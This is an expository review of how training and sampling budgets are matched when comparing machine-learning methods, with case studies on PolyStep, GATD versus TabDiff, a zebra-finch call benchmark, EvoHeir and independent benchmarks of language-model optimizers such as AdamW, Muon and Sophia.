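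Le's experiments show how much a learning rate tuned for another set-up can lower accuracy. OpenAI-ES, one of the methods compared with PolyStep, tries a group of random changes to the weights at each step. Tuning with groups of 32 had selected a learning rate of 0.003. On one image task with groups of 2,048, that rate gave 60.2% accuracy, while 0.03 gave 87.0%. Keeping the old rate would have made OpenAI-ES look about 27 points worse because of one setting. Le also extended the search whenever the best value lay at the edge of the range, which is sensible because the true best value may lie outside it.

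Ideally, both methods are run with the same set of seeds and, for each seed, the same data split and order of examples. Subtracting one score from the other for each seed then cancels the luck that both runs shared. Suppose that five seeds give the new method leads of 0.5, 0.3, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4 points, an average of 0.4. If the methods were equally good, each lead could just as easily have been a deficit of the same size. Five leads have 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations of plus and minus signs, and only two, all plus and all minus, put the average as far from zero as 0.4. The probability of so large a difference by chance, the p-value, is therefore 2/32, or 0.0625.

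With five seeds, a two-sided sign-flip test can't give a p-value below 0.0625, so it can never reach the customary 5% threshold. PolyStep got that value in Le's main experiment, where it beat its best rival on all five seeds. If it also won on a sixth seed, the p-value would fall to 2/64, or 0.031. The size of the lead and how much it varies across seeds matter more to most readers than whether the result crosses the threshold.

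Finally, researchers should report the epoch at which each method scored best, because it shows whether the budget was adequate. On four of Le's tasks, the main competing methods peaked between 0.2% and 25% of the way through their budgets and then levelled off or got worse. More of the same training wouldn't have helped them, although other settings might have. On another task, OpenAI-ES had its best validation score at the very end of a 3,180-step run, a sign that it was undertrained. With a much larger budget and a new learning rate, its test accuracy rose from 80.0% to 86.95%.

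### Units of budget

No unit of training budget is neutral between all methods.

| Unit | Works well when | Misleads when |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs | Batch size and dataset are the same | One method uses larger batches or does extra work outside its epochs |
| Steps | Every step costs about the same | One method does more work per step |
| Tokens | Models are the same size and read each token once | One method reads text that it doesn't train on |
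| Arithmetic operations | The operations run equally fast on the hardware | One method spends its time moving data or can't run in parallel |
| Wall-clock time | The runs use the same machine, with nothing else on it | Machines, software or other users' jobs differ |

When two runs train for the same number of epochs, the one with larger batches takes fewer steps. In an early test for the brain-recording study, batches of 64 improved a measure of fit by 0.0099 after 99 epochs, and batches of 256 improved it by 0.0078. The run with larger batches took a quarter as many steps, so either batch size or the number of steps could have caused the difference. The researchers later fixed the number of steps, which removes this problem, but a run with larger batches then trains on more examples.

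Matching epochs can also leave some computation uncounted. *GradReason* replaces some passes over the training data with weight updates proposed by a language model. Its main comparison matches the number of epochs that use training data, which is reasonable if data is scarce but doesn't account for the computation used to generate the proposals.

Two training budgets can match in one unit and differ widely in another, as with RHO loss, one of the techniques that Kaddour and colleagues tested. RHO loss reads a large group of text sequences, selects the ones most worth learning from and trains only on those. In one set-up it read 15,360 sequences for each training batch of 1,536. Compared with ordinary training for the same number of steps, it trained on the same number of tokens but read ten times as many and took about 5.3 times as long. Matching the two methods by steps would therefore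 give RHO loss more than five times the baseline's computing time.

Counting arithmetic operations accounts for the extra work, and researchers often use this unit when they compare large networks with smaller, pruned ones. But two programs with the same number of operations can differ greatly in speed. Kaddour and colleagues note that the count does not reflect memory access, communication between processors or the extent to which the operations can run in parallel. Eimer and colleagues recommend counting operations when the question is how much computation is done, regardless of how many processors share it.

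Wall-clock time includes all of this, and it is what users pay for. But it changes with the machine, background jobs and the processor's clock rate, and comparing methods by it favors those that are carefully programmed. On one of Le's tasks, OpenAI-ES tested 468 candidate changes per second in groups of 32 and 42,364 per second in groups of 2,048, a 90-fold difference on the same type of machine.

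Researchers must also decide what counts toward the budget, whatever its unit. *Selection Is Not Learning* counts every check and failed attempt toward its method's budget. Kaddour and colleagues counted the work RHO loss does to choose its examples, but not the training of the small helper model it needs, because many later runs could share that model. Either choice is defensible if the paper states it.

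### Reference system time

Kaddour and colleagues proposed a unit called reference system time to keep the realism of wall-clock time without its dependence on the machine. They pick one machine as the reference and measure each method's average time per step on it over 1,000 steps. A run's reference system time is its number of steps multiplied by that average, whichever machine it ran on.

Suppose a step takes 0.40 seconds for the baseline and 0.30 seconds for the new method on the reference machine, and each method gets a budget of 24 hours, or 86,400 seconds.

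- The baseline gets 86,400 / 0.40 = 216,000 steps.
- The new method gets 86,400 / 0.30 = 288,000 steps.

The researchers can then train the models on any machine. On a faster machine where the baseline takes 0.16 seconds per step, its 216,000 steps finish in 9.6 hours but still count as 24 hours. The same run could take 40 hours on a busy shared computer and would also count as 24.

The learning-rate schedule must be defined in the same unit as the budget. Suppose the researchers had instead trained both methods for 216,000 steps, with a linear schedule that reached zero at the last step. The new method would finish after 18 hours and the baseline after 24. If the two scored similarly, the researchers might claim that the new method reached that score in three-quarters of the time. But after 18 hours the baseline would have taken only 162,000 steps, and its learning rate would still be at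 a quarter of its starting value. If its schedule had been planned for 162,000 steps, its score after 18 hours might have been just as good. Kaddour and colleagues found this mistake in several of the papers whose methods they tested. In their own comparisons, which used completed schedules, most of the claimed gains vanished.

Reference system time still depends on the choice of reference machine, and a method that suits one processor may be slow on another. Kaddour and colleagues used one type of graphics processor for the BERT model and another for T5. A method whose steps become slower during training, such as one that enlarges the network partway through, also needs a separate timing for each phase rather than a single average.

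### PolyStep and the choice of unit

Le's work on PolyStep is an unusually clear case of a ranking that depends on the unit used to measure the training budget. Some networks contain hard switches, such as neurons that either fire or don't. Their error changes in jumps, so the gradient gives little or no information about which way to move each weight. At each step, PolyStep tries many small changes to the weights, measures the error after each one, and moves the weights by an average that favours the changes with lower errors. Each trial is a candidate evaluation.

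Le compared PolyStep with OpenAI-ES on a network that sorts pictures of clothing and must pick one of eight internal slots at a time. PolyStep used about 13,200 evaluations per step. OpenAI-ES used 32 per step in the runs matched by steps and time, and 2,048 in the run matched by evaluations.

| Run | Steps | Evaluations | Time | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyStep | 3,180 | 42.01 million | 3,691 s | 86.6 |
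| OpenAI-ES, equal steps | 3,180 | 0.10 million | 98 s | 80.0 |
| OpenAI-ES, equal time | 122,750 | 3.93 million | 3,688 s | 84.2 |
| OpenAI-ES, equal evaluations | 20,514 | 42.01 million | about a fifth of PolyStep's | 86.95 |

PolyStep leads OpenAI-ES by 6.6 points at equal steps and by 2.4 at equal time. At equal evaluations it trails by 0.54 points on the three seeds both methods ran, losing on each. The equal-time lead also depends on using the slower configuration of OpenAI-ES, since the faster one was ahead after about a fifth of the time. Le cautions that the timings are rough because other jobs were sharing the machine.

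The results on other tasks vary:

- On a logic puzzle with 5,000 variables, PolyStep satisfied 98.2% of the conditions and OpenAI-ES 92.9% when each took 1,000 steps. At equal evaluations, OpenAI-ES won by 98.96% to 98.15%.
- On a network that sends each picture to one of four specialised parts, PolyStep led by 90.6% to 82.5% at equal steps, with 496 times as many evaluations. At equal evaluations, the two were 0.03 points apart.
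- On four other image tasks, PolyStep stayed ahead of the rivals that received equal evaluations. Its lead over the closest of them was 2.5 to 14.0 points, compared with 7.0 to 15.3 under the budget based on steps.

Matching budgets in a given unit is sometimes impractical. Two other baselines, MeZO and SPSA, use two evaluations per step, so to match PolyStep's evaluations on one of the handwritten-digit tasks, each would have needed more than five million sequential steps. Le gave them 3,180 steps, so their much lower scores in the main tables are weak evidence of how well they use evaluations. In a smaller experiment with 500,000 evaluations each, PolyStep and MeZO were level on one version of the task, MeZO scored 11 points higher on another, and PolyStep scored 21 points higher on the third.

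The best unit for the budget depends on which resource is scarce. When each evaluation takes a lot of compute, the number of evaluations is the fair measure. When many processors can run evaluations in parallel but steps must run in sequence, counting steps may be justified. A problem arises when a paper reports only the unit that favors its method. Le avoids this by reporting all three units.

### What existing guidelines ask of baselines

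Eimer and colleagues wrote guidelines for COSEAL, a research network that studies how to choose and configure algorithms automatically. Their recommendation is close to the tuned standard. Researchers who tune their own method extensively should ideally tune the baseline just as thoroughly, and they should aim for the best possible performance from every method. All methods should follow the same protocol, which covers both the training time of the final run and the amount of tuning before it. Eimer and colleagues warn, for example, against using 80% of the computing budget on one's own method and very little on the baselines.

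Under the guidelines, authors should also show performance at several points in time, ideally as a curve, so that readers with one hour of computing time can choose differently from readers with seven days. If the learning rate falls to zero during training, a fair curve needs a separate run for each point. Eimer and colleagues don't prescribe one unit of running time, and they invite readers to challenge their recommendations.

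Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023), in *REFORMS*, ask for less. Their 32-item checklist, agreed by 19 researchers, covers scientific studies that use machine learning as evidence, for example to predict children's life outcomes. Authors should justify their choice of baselines and explain how they trained and optimised them. Kapoor and colleagues warn that a baseline chosen by a different procedure from the new model may be weak and make the new model look better than it is. They also include the number of epochs among the hyper-parameters whose selection authors should describe.

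These items would expose a mismatch in training length, but they don't require authors to remove it. A study that compared 300 epochs with 100 could comply by reporting the difference and giving a reason for it. Kapoor and colleagues also exclude from the checklist's scope papers whose main purpose is to improve machine-learning methods, where the confound usually arises, although they suggest parts of the checklist could be useful there.

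## Controls that authors run on their own methods

The people who propose a method are usually best placed to run a matched-budget control on it, because they already have the code, data and settings, but they also have the most to lose from the result. Zagardo's generator of synthetic tables, which had more training epochs and more output steps than its baseline, is a useful example.

### The mismatch that reviewers questioned

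The generator, Geometry-Aware Tabular Diffusion (GATD), produces tables that resemble a real one, which is useful, for example, when an organisation can't share its records. It is a diffusion model, so its network learns to remove noise from data. To make a new row, it starts with pure noise and removes it over many small sampling steps.

Zagardo tries to teach the network explicitly how columns relate to each other. The program scales every column to between −1 and 1. For each pair of columns i and j, it turns the difference between their values into an angle, arctan(vⱼ − vᵢ), and a length, ½ log(1 + (vⱼ − vᵢ)²). The network receives these numbers as inputs and also has to predict them during training. The baseline, TabDiff, is a larger network that has to learn such relationships by itself.

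On each of ten datasets, Zagardo trained GATD for 20,000 epochs and reran TabDiff from its official code at the published 8,000. Each method had three training seeds, and each trained model generated 20 tables. Zagardo used four measures, all of which are better when lower:

- Shape error measures how far the values within each column depart from the real distribution.
- Trend error does the same for the relationships between pairs of columns.
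- Two utility gaps measure how much worse a standard prediction program does on real data after learning from a synthetic table instead of the real one. One gap uses the scores AUROC and R², and the other uses F1 and RMSE.

GATD's average Shape error was 27% lower than TabDiff's, and its Trend error was 20% lower. ICML 2026 reviewers objected that GATD's longer training, not the geometry, might explain the gain. Zagardo called the concern reasonable and retrained GATD for 8,000 epochs with the same number of seeds.

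### GATD and TabDiff at equal epochs

| Run | Epochs | Shape error (%) | Trend error (%) | Utility gap, AUROC or R² (%) | Utility gap, F1 or RMSE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabDiff | 8,000 | 1.187 | 2.048 | 11.4 | 9.7 |
| GATD | 8,000 | 0.854 | 1.68 | 4.7 | 6.1 |
| GATD | 20,000 | 0.862 | 1.65 | 4.8 | 5.6 |

Cutting GATD's training from 20,000 epochs to the baselines' 8,000 barely changes the result. Its lead on Trend error falls from 0.40 to 0.37 points, and its lead on the last utility gap falls from 4.1 to 3.6 points. Shape error was slightly lower after the shorter run, although Zagardo describes the difference as a small benefit of longer training. That difference is tiny compared with the variation between runs. Across 40 comparisons, one for each measure on each dataset, GATD won 27 and tied 3 at 8,000 epochs, and won 29 and tied 2 at 20,000.

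To match the longer training budget, Zagardo also trained TabDiff for 20,000 epochs on six of the ten datasets, with one training seed. The 8,000-epoch run was better or tied in 16 of the 24 comparisons, and Zagardo concludes that TabDiff doesn't benefit from extended training. But that count includes ties. To the three decimals printed, 6 results are identical, 11 favour the shorter run and 7 favour the longer one. Eighteen tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 11 to 7 nearly half the time.

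TabDiff's average Shape error on these six datasets, computed from the printed scores, was about 1.25% at both training lengths, and its average Trend error rose from about 2.3% to 2.5%. GATD's averages were 0.91% and 1.74%, so it also keeps its lead when training lengths are matched, at least on these six datasets.

Zagardo left four datasets out of this control, which weakens it. One of them, Diabetes, accounts for 29% of GATD's average lead on Shape error. TabDiff's Shape error also varied most on Diabetes, at 1.42 with a standard deviation of 0.19, so even a single-seed run there would have been weak evidence. On two of the others, California and Powerplant, TabDiff already had the lower Trend error at 8,000 epochs.

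### Whether the schedule changed with the length

Zagardo doesn't state whether the learning-rate schedule and the window for choosing the best checkpoint changed with the length of training. GATD's learning rate falls linearly to almost zero, and in the 20,000-epoch run the program picks the best checkpoint from epoch 10,000 onwards. That window can't apply to a run of 8,000 epochs, so Zagardo must have used another one, perhaps TabDiff's, which starts at epoch 4,000 and would also cover the second half of the run.

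It is harder to guess whether the learning-rate schedule was shortened too. If it was still set for 20,000 epochs, the learning rate would have been 60% of its starting value at epoch 8,000 (1 − 8,000/20,000 = 0.6). That would normally make the short GATD run look worse than it should. Since the short run did about as well as the long one, the conclusion from matching down holds either way.

The omission matters more for TabDiff. The paper gives no schedule, checkpoint window or new learning rate for the 20,000-epoch runs, and a poor choice could have hidden a real benefit from longer training. This is the usual weakness when researchers train a baseline for longer to match their own method, since they have little reason to spend weeks tuning the older model.

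A separate argument in GATD's favour is that it trained for less time than TabDiff, despite running more epochs. On the same type of graphics processor, 20,000 epochs of GATD took 2.4 hours on average, and 8,000 epochs of TabDiff took 4.1 hours. Both methods use batches of 4,096 rows, so equal epochs are also equal steps, but GATD's steps are much faster because its network has 3.1 million weights on average, against 10.7 million for TabDiff. At 8,000 epochs, GATD would finish in about an hour.

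### Sampling steps are a separate budget

Even with the epochs matched, GATD used 1,000 sampling steps and TabDiff used 50. Zagardo therefore tested GATD with fewer steps, using one training seed for each setting except the default of 1,000. The times below are for Adult, one of the ten datasets.

| Generator | Sampling steps | Shape error (%) | Trend error (%) | Utility gap, AUROC or R² (%) | Utility gap, F1 or RMSE (%) | Time per table |
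|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabDiff | 50 | 1.187 | 2.048 | 11.4 | 9.7 | 35 s |
| GATD | 50 | 1.546 | 1.957 | 4.6 | 7.2 | 2.5 s |
| GATD | 100 | 1.125 | 1.714 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 5 s |
| GATD | 1,000 | 0.862 | 1.647 | 4.8 | 5.6 | about 50 s |

At 50 steps, GATD's Shape error is 30% higher than TabDiff's. GATD has the better average on the other three measures but wins only 20 of the 40 individual comparisons. At 100 steps, it leads on all four averages and wins 30 of the 40. The unit again matters, because a GATD step on this dataset takes about a fourteenth as long as a TabDiff step. GATD is the better choice for someone with five seconds, although the two methods draw at 50 steps each.

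In all of Zagardo's comparisons, TabDiff used 50 sampling steps, so the paper doesn't show how much TabDiff would gain from 1,000. Zagardo also didn't run GATD with 8,000 epochs and 50 sampling steps. The 8,000-epoch run used the default 1,000 sampling steps, so GATD had 20 times as many as TabDiff when it achieved its 28% lead on Shape error. With both training and sampling budgets matched, GATD's Shape error would probably be close to 1.5, since training length made so little difference at 1,000 steps, but that is a guess.

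### The same network with and without the new idea

The best evidence that the geometry itself helps is Zagardo's comparison of GATD with the same network trained without the angles and lengths. Both versions used the same hyper-parameters, epochs and sampling steps, so neither mismatch with TabDiff can explain the difference between them.

| Model | Shape error (%) | Trend error (%) | Utility gap, AUROC or R² (%) | Utility gap, F1 or RMSE (%) |
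|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabDiff | 1.19 | 2.05 | 11.4 | 9.7 |
| GATD's network, no geometry | 1.23 | 1.95 | 6.9 | 5.8 |
| GATD | 0.862 | 1.65 | 4.8 | 5.6 |

Without the geometry, the simple network is slightly worse than TabDiff on Shape error, so the whole gain on that measure depends on the geometric method. When the network received the angles and lengths as inputs but was not trained to predict them, its Shape error was 1.28%, no better than without them. Across three types of network, the geometric method also lowered Shape error in 27 of 30 comparisons and Trend error in 25 of 30.

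The last utility gap falls from TabDiff's 9.7% to 5.8% without the geometry, and to 5.6% with it. About 95% of the gain over TabDiff must therefore come from other differences, such as the smaller network, its settings or the extra sampling steps. Zagardo acknowledges that the geometry has no reliable effect on this measure across the three networks.

News, a single dataset, accounts for about 80% of GATD's 6.6-point lead on the other utility measure. Even a model trained on the real News table explains only 9% of the variation in the outcome, so small absolute differences become large percentages.

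### Rerunning a baseline that was still improving

Papers that introduce a benchmark instead of a method can also have uneven training budgets. In *Who Called?*, Basha, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 ways of identifying which zebra finch in a small group made a call. Their dataset, V33DA, has 33,625 calls recorded by five microphones and three cameras, along with each bird's position. A vibration sensor on each bird provides the correct answer, which the models don't receive.

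One baseline, SELDnet, trained for 60 epochs in the main test, while most of the others trained for 8 because they had to run on many more splits of the data. Learning curves showed that at least one of these, CST-former, a network from research on locating sounds, was still improving at epoch 8 when tested on one new group of birds. Basha and colleagues therefore reran CST-former for 60 epochs with the same architecture, optimizer, data splits and seeds. They did the same for a model built on the Whisper speech recogniser and, as a check, for ACCDOA, one of the best methods in the benchmark.

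| Method | Test | Accuracy at original length (%) | Accuracy at 60 epochs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CST-former | A bird whose calls were not in training | 15.0 | 19.9 |
| CST-former | A new group of birds | 30.0 | 33.7 |
| Whisper model | A bird whose calls were not in training | 12.1 | 11.7 |
| Whisper model | A new group of birds | 31.4 | 30.3 |
| ACCDOA | A bird whose calls were not in training | 55.4 | 56.7 |
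| ACCDOA | Familiar birds on new dates | 65.6 | 67.1 |

The CST-former baseline was undertrained. Its best checkpoints in the long runs came between epochs 23 and 55, well after the original runs had ended. Even with the extra training, it scored 19.9% on a test where picking a bird at random is right 27.0% of the time. A model can score below chance because the held-out bird appears in the training recordings but is always silent, so the model can learn that this bird never calls.

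The control therefore changed one score but not the main conclusion, which is that methods that use the positions of the sound and the birds can handle unfamiliar birds, while methods that recognise individual voices can't. CST-former's gap to ACCDOA on an unfamiliar bird shrank only from 40.4 points to 36.8. The original mismatch also favoured SELDnet, a method that recognises individual voices. It trained for far more epochs than most of its rivals and still scored 0% on this test. More epochs wouldn't help, because SELDnet has one output for each bird and the output for the held-out bird never gets a positive example.

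Basha and colleagues didn't rerun the other methods that had trained for 8 epochs, which would have taken roughly eight days on their single graphics card at the speeds they report. They chose to rerun the model with a visibly unfinished curve, one that seemed unlikely to improve and one strong performer. This is a sensible way to use a small amount of computing time, but it leaves some uncertainty about the order of the methods in the middle of the table.

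### A gain that needs a large enough budget

EvoHeir, the method in *Selection Is Not Learning*, came last of four at 0.8 times its default budget but first at the default and above. The accounting in the paper's appendix helps explain why. In each of ten rounds, EvoHeir trains two copies of a language model, chooses a starting point from these and the current model, and uses worked solutions to correct its mistakes. It accepts the resulting model only if that model beats the current one on new questions.

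All this costs 72.7 units over the ten rounds before any ordinary training of the model, compared with 49.0 for a plain loop that trains one copy. With a total budget of C units, fixed costs of F and K copies, each copy gets

steps per round = (C − F) / (10 × K × 0.17), rounded down,

where 0.17 is the cost of one training step.

| Total budget | EvoHeir, steps per copy | Plain loop, steps |
|---|---|---|
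| 123.7 units (EvoHeir's default) | 15 | 43 |
| 99.0 units (0.8 of the default) | 7 | 29 |

Cutting the total budget by a fifth removes more than half of each EvoHeir copy's training steps but only a third of the plain loop's.

The paper's headline results compare methods after ten rounds each, not at equal budgets. EvoHeir beats its strongest rival, Agent0, by 0.55 to 2.40 points on the average of seven maths tests, depending on the language model. The equal-budget study covers only one of the four language models and compares EvoHeir with the plain loop and two variants of its own design, but not with Agent0. The paper therefore doesn't show whether EvoHeir would still beat Agent0 at an equal budget. The budget units are the researchers' own estimates, not measured hours or arithmetic operations.

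### Do AI agents win by using more computing time?

AI agents now develop new methods too, and their gains raise a similar question. *Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists* (Lu, Konan and Liu, 2026) turned 1,000 machine-learning papers into a collection of tasks called Scientist World. AI agents reproduced each paper's original method, and its result became the score to beat. On ten of the tasks, other agents beat the reproduced method in 84% of attempts when they started from its code, and in 74% when they had to design a method from scratch.

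To limit gains from extra computing, Lu and colleagues gave all attempts at a task the same computing budget. A task's rules can also fix the model size, the amount of data or the computing budget when the paper isn't about these. When Lu and colleagues checked whether attempts that used more resources scored higher, computing hours explained 0% of the variance in scores and the number of actions an agent took explained 2%. They concluded that the leading models make better use of the same resources.

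This is good evidence that the agents' ranking doesn't simply reflect how many hours they used, but weaker evidence about the comparison with the original papers. Every attempt had the same cap, so the analysis can't show what ten times the budget would do. An attempt's total hours also cover all its experiments, 25 on average, so they are closer to a tuning budget than a training budget. Two agents could use equal hours even if one trained its final method for twice as many epochs as the other, and only the task's rules prevent that.

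The remaining worry is that a reproduced method designed for a large experiment may be undertrained or badly tuned in a small one. The agents that built the tasks were allowed to shrink the experiments to save computing time, and the median paper needed only 0.4 hours on a graphics processor. An agent with 25 experiments then has many chances to find better settings. Lu and colleagues found the reproduced scores within a small margin of the published ones in 99% of the tasks, which makes this problem less likely. A direct control would give the original method the same number of tuning runs as the agent.

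### Which controls reach publication

Authors decide which budgets to match, which datasets and how many seeds to use, and whether to publish the result. Because they can withhold unfavourable results, published controls are a poor guide to how often gains survive at equal budgets. Suppose that 100 papers have mismatched training budgets and that the gain would disappear at equal budgets in 50 of them. If authors publish the control in 40 of the 50 cases where the gain survives and in 10 of the 50 where it doesn't, 80% of the published controls will be favourable, although the gain survives in only 50% of the papers. Some authors whose gain disappears will also abandon the method and publish no paper.

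None of this makes an individual control wrong. GATD's lead at 8,000 epochs was measured over ten datasets and three seeds, and the experimenter's motives don't change the numbers. Authors also publish unfavorable results, such as GATD's Shape error at 50 sampling steps and EvoHeir's last place at the smaller budget.

Reviewers can reduce the selection problem by asking for a control before anyone knows how it will turn out, as they did with GATD's epochs. But they can only ask about differences they notice. If a reviewer had asked for one GATD run with both of TabDiff's budgets, 8,000 epochs and 50 sampling steps, that run would have closed the largest gap in the paper's evidence and taken about an hour of training per dataset and seed.

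## Independent benchmarks of language-model training at equal budgets

People who propose a training technique usually also produce most of the evidence for it and control the baselines, which *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* describes as a conflict of interest. Several groups have therefore compared many published techniques in their own code, with the same budget for each. Most of this work concerns language models, which take so much computing power to train that even a modest speedup saves a lot of money. The disputed claims are mostly about how much less data or time a new technique needs to reach the same result.

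The baseline is nearly always AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models. It keeps running averages of each weight's recent gradients and of their squares, and uses them to give each weight its own step size. It also applies weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step.

### Six techniques at 6, 12 and 24 hours

In 2023, Kaddour and colleagues tested six techniques from three families:

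- Layer stacking and layer dropping make some training steps cheaper. Layer stacking starts with a shallow network and doubles its depth twice during training by copying its layers. Layer dropping skips random layers.
- Selective backprop and RHO loss choose which examples to learn from. Selective backprop favours the examples with the largest errors. RHO loss favours those on which the model does much worse than a small helper model.
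- Lion and Sophia are optimizers meant to replace AdamW. Lion moves every weight by the same amount and decides only the direction. Sophia estimates how sharply the error curves, and its inventors claimed that it was twice as fast as AdamW.

The researchers trained BERT, which learns by filling in missing words, and T5, which learns to write out missing passages. Each run had 6, 12 or 24 hours of reference system time, and its learning-rate schedule ended when the time ran out. The BERT baseline followed a published recipe for training a model on one GPU in a day, so it suited budgets of this size. The tuning budgets were small. For layer stacking, for example, the researchers tried three schedules for doubling the number of layers.

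After training, each T5 model learned to follow written instructions and then took a test that compares its answers with reference answers. These are the average scores over three seeds, where higher is better:

| Method | 6 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW baseline | 34.2 | 38.3 | 39.5 |
| Layer stacking | 38.9 | 39.2 | 38.9 |
| Layer dropping | 31.5 | 34.4 | 38.0 |
| Lion | 20.8 | 30.7 | 33.7 |
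| Sophia | 26.7 | 31.5 | 34.1 |

Layer stacking led the baseline by 4.7 points at 6 hours and 0.9 at 12, and trailed it by 0.6 at 24. It still speeds up training for anyone with little computing time, since it scored higher after 6 hours than the baseline did after 12. But its inventors and a rival could have reported opposite results without either making a mistake, if the inventors had tested at 6 hours and the rival at 24.

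The BERT results are less clear. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, layer stacking scored slightly below the baseline at 6 hours (76.8 against 77.1) and above it at 24 hours (79.4 against 78.3). The 24-hour lead was no larger than the baseline's standard deviation across the three seeds, 1.1 points. Kaddour and colleagues conclude that no technique improved results on such tests at 24 hours. This fits the results for T5 and for SuperGLUE, a harder collection on which layer stacking and the baseline were 0.1 points apart, but three seeds are too few to rule out a gain on GLUE. Lion and Sophia did clearly worse on GLUE, scoring 71.4 and 72.3 at 24 hours against 77.9 for a baseline that used the same number format.

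Kaddour and colleagues also checked whether the techniques failed only because of their extra computation. In a 12-hour experiment, they didn't count the time that selective backprop and RHO loss spend choosing examples, so both techniques got as many training steps as the baseline. Error on held-out text was slightly lower with RHO loss than with the baseline (2.19 against 2.21) and slightly higher with selective backprop (2.23). On GLUE, RHO loss scored about 0.6 points lower than the baseline, and selective backprop scored about the same. Sophia was no faster than AdamW even when the time it spends estimating curvature wasn't counted. A more efficient implementation would therefore be unlikely to help these methods much.

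All of these runs were short by industrial standards. The 24-hour T5 scored 39.5, compared with 41.0 for the original T5, and the BERT model was also a little below the original. Kaddour and colleagues argue that a technique meant to save computation should work well when computation is limited. But Lion's deficit on T5 fell from 13.4 points at 6 hours to 5.8 at 24, and it might have kept shrinking with longer training.

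### How much a tuned AdamW improves

The schedules in that study matched the budget, but a baseline can also have the wrong learning rate. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on language models of 130 million to 1.2 billion weights. They traced a common weakness in AdamW baselines to the settings that OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020, which several inventors of optimizers had adopted. On a model of about 100 million weights, changing the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast.

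This matters a great deal for claimed speedups, because speedups measured at the same final error multiply:

claimed speedup = (tokens untuned AdamW needs ÷ tokens tuned AdamW needs) × (tokens tuned AdamW needs ÷ tokens the new optimizer needs).

If tuning accounts for a factor of 2, a claimed twofold speedup includes no gain from the new optimizer. Wen and colleagues found a factor of 2 at most, on one small model, so that factor can't be deducted from every published claim.

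To give every optimizer a fair chance, the researchers started from settings close to those its inventors had used. They then varied one hyper-parameter at a time, kept any value that lowered the error by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change helped that much. In one AdamW example, doubling the warm-up and halving the batch size reduced the error from 3.298 to 3.263. They did this for six combinations of model size and training length, and for six more they retuned only the hyper-parameters whose best values had shifted. At 1.2 billion weights, a full search for every optimizer would have taken too much computation, so they predicted the best settings from the smaller models. When they ran a full search for AdamW at that size, the error was only 0.003 lower than with the predicted settings.

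They measured speed in tokens. For each model size, they fitted a curve to AdamW's error at several training lengths and used it to calculate how many tokens AdamW would need to match each rival's error. If a rival reached some error with 10 billion tokens and AdamW would need 13 billion by the curve's estimate, the rival's speedup would be 1.3.

Wen and colleagues found no optimizer more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW, although the inventors of several had claimed a factor of 2. The best ones, Muon, SOAP and Kron, treat a layer's weights as a table and adjust the whole update together instead of handling each weight separately. These matrix-based optimizers were about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW on models up to 520 million weights, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. At that size, models trained with AdamW and Muon averaged 67.15% and 66.98% on ten language tests,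 so the speedup no longer produced better answers. NAdamW, a small variation on AdamW, was about as fast as Muon. SOAP's inventors had tuned AdamW separately and claimed a factor of only 1.4, the claim closest to the measured results.

The researchers found that Sophia gave no significant speedup over AdamW for models under 0.5 billion weights. This finding carries extra weight because three of the four researchers, Hall, Ma and Liang, had helped to invent Sophia. Sophia's inventors had tuned AdamW's peak learning rate in the original comparison, but the program that supplied the training text hadn't fully shuffled the text. This made a much lower learning rate look best for AdamW, which weakened the baseline.

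### Tuning and training length are separate problems

The twofold gain for AdamW came from tuning, since both versions were trained on the same amount of text. A matched-budget control would not have detected the problem.

Wen and colleagues found that training length affects how optimizers rank even after tuning. They measure length relative to the Chinchilla rule, a common guideline of about 20 training tokens per weight, or about 2.6 billion tokens for a model of 130 million weights. Muon was the best optimizer at one to four times this length, but SOAP and Kron overtook it at eight times. At sixteen times, SOAP also beat Muon on a model of 300 million weights. Every run completed its schedule, so unfinished schedules can't explain the change in ranking.

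The optimizers' error curves can cross several times during a run as the learning rate falls, so Wen and colleagues advise comparing only finished models. A badly chosen weight decay, for instance, can make the error fall faster at first and then level off too early. They also found that poor tuning can change results by as much as the difference between methods. In one of the longer experiments, doubling SOAP's learning rate from its best value eliminated its lead over MARS, an optimizer closely related to AdamW.

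### A rival ranking

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, ranked optimizers differently. They compared 11 optimizers by training 2,900 models, using about 30,000 hours of GPU time. On their largest model, with 720 million weights, AdEMAMix and MARS were the clear winners. AdEMAMix adds a second, slower running average of past gradients to AdamW, and MARS is meant to make AdamW's updates less noisy. Neither uses the matrix approach that did best in the other study.

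They also disagree about SOAP. Wen and colleagues found that its advantage over AdamW grew with the amount of training. Semenov and colleagues found that, on the 720-million-weight model, SOAP beat AdamW at or below the Chinchilla length, but AdamW overtook it in longer training.

Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement largely to batch size. Small batches give noisy gradients, and optimizers that average more past gradients, such as AdEMAMix or MARS, benefit from smoothing that noise. Large batches leave less noise to smooth. Semenov and colleagues did their most thorough tuning with batches of roughly 16,000 and 131,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000.

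The noise explanation has two problems. The experiments with 720 million weights used batches of about a million tokens, and AdEMAMix and MARS still came first. MARS also did poorly with the smallest batches and improved as they grew, which is the opposite of what that explanation predicts.

Tuning is a more convincing explanation. To save computation, Semenov and colleagues tuned each optimizer near the Chinchilla length and mostly kept the settings for longer runs. They checked this on a small model by trying five learning rates at eight times the tuning length, and the original choice still worked for most optimizers. But SOAP and the improved version of Muon did best at 0.002, the highest rate tested, so their best rates may have been higher. Wen and colleagues generally found the best rates for their 520-million-weight model between 0.004 and 0.008, and they tuned Muon's rate separately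 for the layers that turn words into numbers. The matrix-based optimizers may therefore have been at a disadvantage in the study by Semenov and colleagues.

AdEMAMix's first place is harder to assess. Wen and colleagues didn't test it, so the two studies disagree about MARS, Muon and SOAP, but not about AdEMAMix. Pagliardini is also the first author of the paper that introduced AdEMAMix, so this benchmark isn't fully independent of its winner. The group released its code and settings, so others can check the result. A direct test would run all four optimizers with batches of a million tokens and learning rates ranging up to at least 0.008.

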